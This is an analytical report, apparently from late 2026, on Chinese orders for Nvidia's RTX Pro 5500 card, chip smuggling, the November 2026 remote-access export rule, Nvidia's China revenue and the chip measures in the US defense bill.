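Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, makes a processor with 96 GB of HBM and 700 GB per second of link bandwidth. Alibaba can use it in its own cloud, and switching is easier there than it would be for an outside customer because Alibaba controls the software. T-Head's output is hard to judge, since chips that Alibaba uses itself may never appear as sales.

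Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and Cambricon to gain most from the move away from Nvidia and AMD. If few foreign chips arrive, however, domestic makers could reach a 90% share even while Chinese companies are badly short of chips.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smuggling has probably given China more computing power than the RTX Pro 5500 will by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about three times what 700,000 RTX Pro 5500 cards would add. Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

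Some of the newest chips have evidently reached Chinese developers too. The US government says that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud services (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence. A model's published parameters keep traces of the random numbers its developers started from, and different Nvidia chips produce slightly different patterns. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

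The fingerprint shows which hardware created the starting values. It does not prove that the same chips did the training, or that they were in China, since a developer could have rented them abroad.

Running a chatbot on smuggled hardware is expensive. The $1.1 million price of a black-market Blackwell system would buy about 96 RTX Pro 5500s at the price quoted to large buyers. If the system contains eight B300s, the 96 cards would together have twice its memory bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory, although the buyer would still need servers to put them in. Companies that must pay black-market prices will probably keep the smuggled systems for training.

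### Rented computing and the November 19 rule

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so US rules did not stop a foreign data center from renting out chips to Chinese companies that it could not have shipped to China, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

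A new rule narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments. The main provisions, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), are:

- Suppliers need a license if they know that controlled chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
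- The limit applies to linked data centers as a group if they share work and data as one system.
- Data centers that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
- Exports of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exclusion for customers whose parent company is American.

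An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Running that many chips at 40% of their 16-bit speed, a company could repeat Kimi K2's training run in almost four months. The rule therefore allows moderate projects but not the very large clusters that frontier developers now use.

The rule covers only chips that already fall under the export controls. If the RTX Pro 5500 is outside entry 3A090, as press reports imply, a data center in Malaysia could apparently install large numbers of the cards and rent them to Alibaba without a license under this rule. Those cards would come from the same limited production, so renting them would not solve the shortage.

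Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Computing power is only part of the problem for both companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train on their models' answers, a technique called distillation, and one source blamed this for part of Z.AI's delay. Moonshot's forecast describes a complete loss of access, but the rule may not cause that because operators can apply for licenses. Developers also have an incentive to say the rule will hurt, since BIS is taking comments on it until January 19.

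As one would expect, the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centers have approached American customers to replace Chinese ones. But a 7% fall is small enough that it could have other causes.

The RTX Pro 5500 could handle some of the inference that Chinese companies run abroad. It would be a poor replacement for the training clusters that Moonshot fears losing, so even full delivery of the orders would not make up for their loss.

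### Slower services or a protected market

Forecasts for Chinese AI have become more pessimistic. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors because of export controls, immature domestic chips and the campaign against distillation. The card shortage can account for only a little of this, because it affects running models more than developing them, and most of the missing cards could not have arrived before 2027 anyway.

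The shortfall's effects are more likely to appear in products. A company that lacks inference chips can charge more, limit how much each customer uses, or offer a smaller model. It can also move chips from training to inference, so the shortfall would slow research indirectly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can outbid smaller companies for the available chips, so start-ups and customers of rental companies such as Tansun may feel the shortage first.

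The shortage may instead be good for Chinese chipmakers. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Huawei is becoming central to Chinese AI as the US closes off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If Nvidia cannot deliver, companies have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which makes it easier to buy more of them later.

Investors seem to have seen the card as a threat to domestic suppliers. Shares in Chinese chip companies fell on September 28, the first trading day after The Information reported that Beijing intended to approve purchases of the card. The one-day fall does not show how many sales Huawei or Cambricon would have lost, and it came when expected supply was 500,000 cards a quarter, about three times the level in later forecasts.

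Both readings are probably right, because Chinese chipmakers can gain customers without being able to serve them all. Filling a gap of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 would take more than a year of Huawei's estimated output, and other customers presumably already want most of that. In the short run, the shortage is likely to bring domestic makers higher prices and more committed customers rather than many more sales. If they can expand production in 2027 and 2028, their sales could grow substantially.

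Beijing's decisions may matter more than Nvidia's production. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have nearly three times the combined computing speed of 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s, and China could admit them without waiting for Nvidia to make more chips. It has not done so, which suggests that the government will accept some shortage to protect its chip industry. A few hundred thousand of the weaker RTX Pro 5500s would ease the shortage slightly and take little business from Huawei, which may be why officials seem willing to approve them.

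## Nvidia's China business and the dispute over export controls

One buyer projects 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, which would bring Nvidia about $8 billion, as much as it earned every six days in its latest quarter. The card therefore matters less to Nvidia's finances than to the debate in Washington over chip sales to China, where every side can cite the orders in its favor.

### What the cards would earn

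Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the 13 weeks to October 25, 2026, about $1.27 billion a day. The table compares that with the delivery forecasts, using the $11,400 price quoted to the largest buyers.

| Cards | What the number represents | Revenue | Time Nvidia took to earn as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1% of the orders, by early March 2027 | $0.7 billion | 13 hours |
| 700,000 | One buyer's projection to the end of 2027 | $8.0 billion | 6 days |
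| 3 million | Reported worldwide maximum for 2027 | $34 billion | 27 days |
| 6 million | All the Chinese orders | $68 billion | 54 days |

Nvidia would receive somewhat less, because distributors and server makers keep part of the price. Its revenue rose by $19.6 billion from one quarter to the next, more than twice what 700,000 cards would bring in over all of 2027.

Sales of the cards would be easier to see in Edge Computing, the smaller of Nvidia's two segments, which covers hardware outside data centers and should include workstation cards. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $8.2 billion in revenue from Edge Computing and $107.6 billion from data centers. Chinese purchases of 64,000 cards a month would add about $2.2 billion a quarter to the segment, an increase of more than 25%.

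The choice of segment also affects how to read Nvidia's forecast. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion this quarter and assumes no data-center computing revenue from China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China at all, but the forecast's assumption doesn't cover workstation cards if Nvidia counts them under Edge Computing. The cards would barely affect this quarter's revenue anyway. The quarter ends on January 31, and 5,000 cards by then would be worth $57 million, well within the forecast's 3% margin of error. Nvidia's next forecast, due around late February, is the first that the card could noticeably affect.

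### How Nvidia lost most of its Chinese sales

In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. A fifth of the latest quarter's data-center revenue would be about $21.5 billion. Delivering all 6 million cards within a year would bring in only $17 billion a quarter. This comparison probably overstates the loss, since Chinese companies might not have increased their spending as fast as American ones did.

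Nvidia's sales in China fell after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, then partly recovered with the compliant H20. In the year to January 2025, China and Hong Kong brought in $17.1 billion, or 13% of total revenue. When Washington began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

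The Trump administration reversed its decision three months later, as Becher describes, but sales did not recover. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors that large orders had not materialized. This year's orders may not turn into revenue either.

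Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that Nvidia once supplied almost all of China's AI data-center chips and that the restrictions reduced its share to practically zero, according to BNN Bloomberg. That may fairly describe Nvidia's direct sales at their lowest point, but Chinese companies still run Nvidia chips they bought earlier, rent others abroad and buy smuggled ones. Huang also has a commercial reason to make the loss sound total.

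### Where H200 sales stand

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. By May, Washington had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, but none had received an H200.

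On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China but had stopped shipping the licensed ones, AsiaOne reports. An H200 usually costs more than $20,000, so $2.4 billion would pay for at most 120,000, far fewer than the roughly 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, or the Hong Kong count may be too high.

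Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) treats the halt as the end of the arrangement. Beijing's import limits are one likely reason for the halt, since there is little point in adding to a stock of chips that customers cannot bring into China.

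Huang had resigned a week earlier, partly over a relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to Technopolis News. He returned to the job later in November. On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

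As of early December, the US government still allowed H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia was not making them. Kress's statement concerned chips that need a license, so it probably does not cover the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia has given no public sign of withdrawing the card from China, but its directors now have a stronger reason to ask whether BIS agrees that a product ordered by the million for data centers is a workstation card.

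### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia responded to news of the orders by blaming "outdated" US controls, as Stan reports, and it has also blamed China's import limits. It argues more broadly that Chinese companies will buy AI chips whatever Washington does, and that if they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Chinese rivals and the US will lose income and influence.

The orders are good evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware, even if they overstate the demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for a deliberately slowed card that costs about as much as a Huawei chip with better specifications. But opponents of sales can argue that this demand suggests the controls are working, because buyers this eager for a second-rate Nvidia card probably lack good alternatives.

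The claim about rivals is more contested. Technopolis News reports that Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he argued in December that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. The risk is real, because companies that adapt their software to Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia.

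The RTX Pro 5500 is an awkward example for him, though. If Nvidia can ship it without a license, as seems likely, US rules are not stopping it from delivering 6 million. Buyers who turn to Huawei in 2027 after receiving an eighth of their order will do so mainly because Nvidia made too few cards. Nvidia could reply that nobody would have ordered millions of workstation cards if the B300 had been legal. That is probably true, but B300s are also scarce, and Chinese buyers would have had to compete with American companies for them.

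Beijing also chooses to protect Huawei, as its treatment of the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200 shows. Lifting every US control would not change that policy. Nvidia partly concedes this by blaming both governments.

Huang defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, EconoTimes reports. In a dispute, Washington could cut off supply to developers who depend on Nvidia's chips and software. But the H20 halt of April 2025 showed Chinese officials that danger and gave them a reason to reduce the dependence, so this kind of influence is hard to use more than once or twice.

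The argument about income is weak at present, because Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year with little help from China and does not need Chinese sales to pay for research. The US government would not gain much from this card either. Its 25% share of $2.4 billion in H200 sales would be $600 million, but that arrangement covers licensed chips, and Nvidia would presumably owe nothing on a card that needs no license.

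Opponents could also call the controls outdated. The published limits on speed date from 2023, when export policy focused on training, and they don't cover memory size, which matters more for running models.

### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 letter that powerful chips should not go to China at all. His position also covers chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes. The reasoning is that computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI can be, that highly capable AI brings military and political power, and that China cannot make enough good chips itself. Amodei had written in January 2025 that the most advanced AI would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could prevent China from getting them.

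Defenders of the sales can argue that the RTX Pro 5500 is not a powerful chip in this sense, because it is poorly suited to training large models and its main buyers want it for chatbots and other consumer services. But quantity can make up for some of that weakness, and no US rule limits how many of the cards Nvidia may sell. On the lower estimate, all 6 million cards would nearly double the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. They would also free better chips for training. Both effects would be modest with 700,000 cards.

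The military argument has wide support in Congress. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she knew of no American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the US. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

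Most of the cards' known buyers are consumer internet companies, and US law already forbids sales to Chinese military users. But American officials have almost no way to check what runs on a server in China. Which companies count as military is also disputed. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent rejects that description. The listing does not by itself prohibit Nvidia from selling to Tencent.

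The orders most strongly support the claim that China cannot replace American chips. Companies with enough good domestic chips would have little reason to request 6 million cards, even if that number is somewhat exaggerated. Chinese companies could still get around a ban by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. A legal supply of weaker cards might take some customers away from the smugglers.

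A ban on chips alone would also give Huawei more customers, as Nvidia argues. That helps explain why Amodei wants to restrict chipmaking equipment too, since Huawei gains less from a captive market if it cannot buy the machines to supply it. The case for a complete chip ban is therefore weaker if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling and repairing those machines.

Both men have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs scarce chips itself.

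For now, the shortage makes the legal limit less important. If Washington banned the card, China would lose roughly the 700,000 cards it expects by the end of 2027, not 6 million. If Washington raised the speed limit, Nvidia would have no more chips to send, but each one could do more work. In the RTX 5090, the GB202 chip runs about 40% faster than the limit allows and has 28% more memory bandwidth than in the RTX Pro 5500. The rules therefore still reduce what China gets from each chip, and they will matter much more if production ever catches up with demand.

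### Putting American customers first

A third position is to allow some sales to China, but only after American buyers have what they need. The Gain AI Act would have required chipmakers to give US customers the first chance to buy. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied against it last year with White House support, and that Congress left it out of the annual defense bill.

The H200 rule of January 2026 contains a similar idea. An exporter must show that US supply is sufficient and may send China no more than half the volume of a product that it sells to US customers. The rule doesn't apply to the RTX Pro 5500, which needs no license. If it did, Nvidia would have to sell 1.4 million of the cards in the US before it could send China 700,000. US customers are very unlikely to buy that many, so the rule would cut Chinese deliveries far below even the current forecasts.

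It is doubtful that American AI companies lose anything when a card goes to China. ABC News lists advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory among the scarce inputs for AI chips, and the RTX Pro 5500 uses neither. It competes for parts mainly with the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The 700,000 cards would use as many GB202 chips as 700,000 RTX 5090s and as much memory as 1.8 million of them, so American gamers are more likely than American AI developers to go without.

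The argument is stronger for wafers and memory in the longer run, because manufacturers can shift some of their production between products. But Nvidia's supply commitments stood at $390 billion in November, according to secwatch.observer. If each card costs $3,000 to build, as assumed earlier, 700,000 cards would use about $2.1 billion, or only 0.5% of that. Filling the whole Chinese order would take $18 billion, or nearly 5%, and American customers would then have better grounds for complaint.

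### The chip measures in the defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defense policy, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures that might not pass alone. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

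The chip measures entered the Senate version of the NDAA in July, when Republican senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act included (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD then asked the Trump administration to remove or soften the measures. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving them out because they could harm the American chip industry.

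That effort appears to be failing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott signaled his support for the measures for the first time on December 3. Faisal says he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the leaders were expected to release the package within days. The Washington Sun reported the same day that lawmakers were also seeking President Trump's approval, so the measures were not yet certain to become law.

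| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on the RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of "Blackwell-class" chips to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips; limits on remote access | Probably none, but the definition matters |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Probably none, unless it covers chips that need no license |
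| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment | Indirect |

The main doubt comes from the phrase "Blackwell-class", because the RTX Pro 5500's GB202 is a Blackwell chip. A law that banned the whole generation by name would block the card. It would also block cheap gaming cards, which Congress probably does not want. US chip controls normally define products by performance, and Faisal describes the ban as a limit on chips more advanced than the H200. The RTX Pro 5500 is from a newer generation than the H200 but, if it complies with the present limits, has less than a third of its speed. Congress's 30-day review would not apply to the card either, because there would be no license to review.

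If the final text covered the card, Nvidia could ship Chinese buyers only the cards that had left its suppliers before the ban took effect. An eighteen-month ban starting in January 2027 would last until July 2028, well past the end of the published delivery forecasts.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would let companies show where their chips are through inspections, written statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him tracking was technically possible. The industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Tracking would be less useful for a card that may legally go to China, though it could help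 reveal whether one had ended up with a military user.

The MATCH Act could increase demand for the card. It would restrict equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and require companies to get US permission to service restricted machines in China. If that slowed Huawei's production, Chinese companies would need even more of the chips Nvidia could still sell them.

Huang now says he supports the bills. At the hearing, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, Faisal reports. Nvidia has less to lose by supporting the bills than it would have had a year ago, because it has already stopped selling the H200 in China and cannot sell its Blackwell data-center chips there. The RTX Pro 5500 may be the most valuable product it can still offer Chinese AI companies, and the bills seem unlikely to restrict it.

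The Commerce Department could still restrict the card without Congress. Its November rule on remote access was the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, to testify on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he refuses. If senators ask him about the RTX Pro 5500, his answer could be the first public statement on whether BIS considers it a workstation product.
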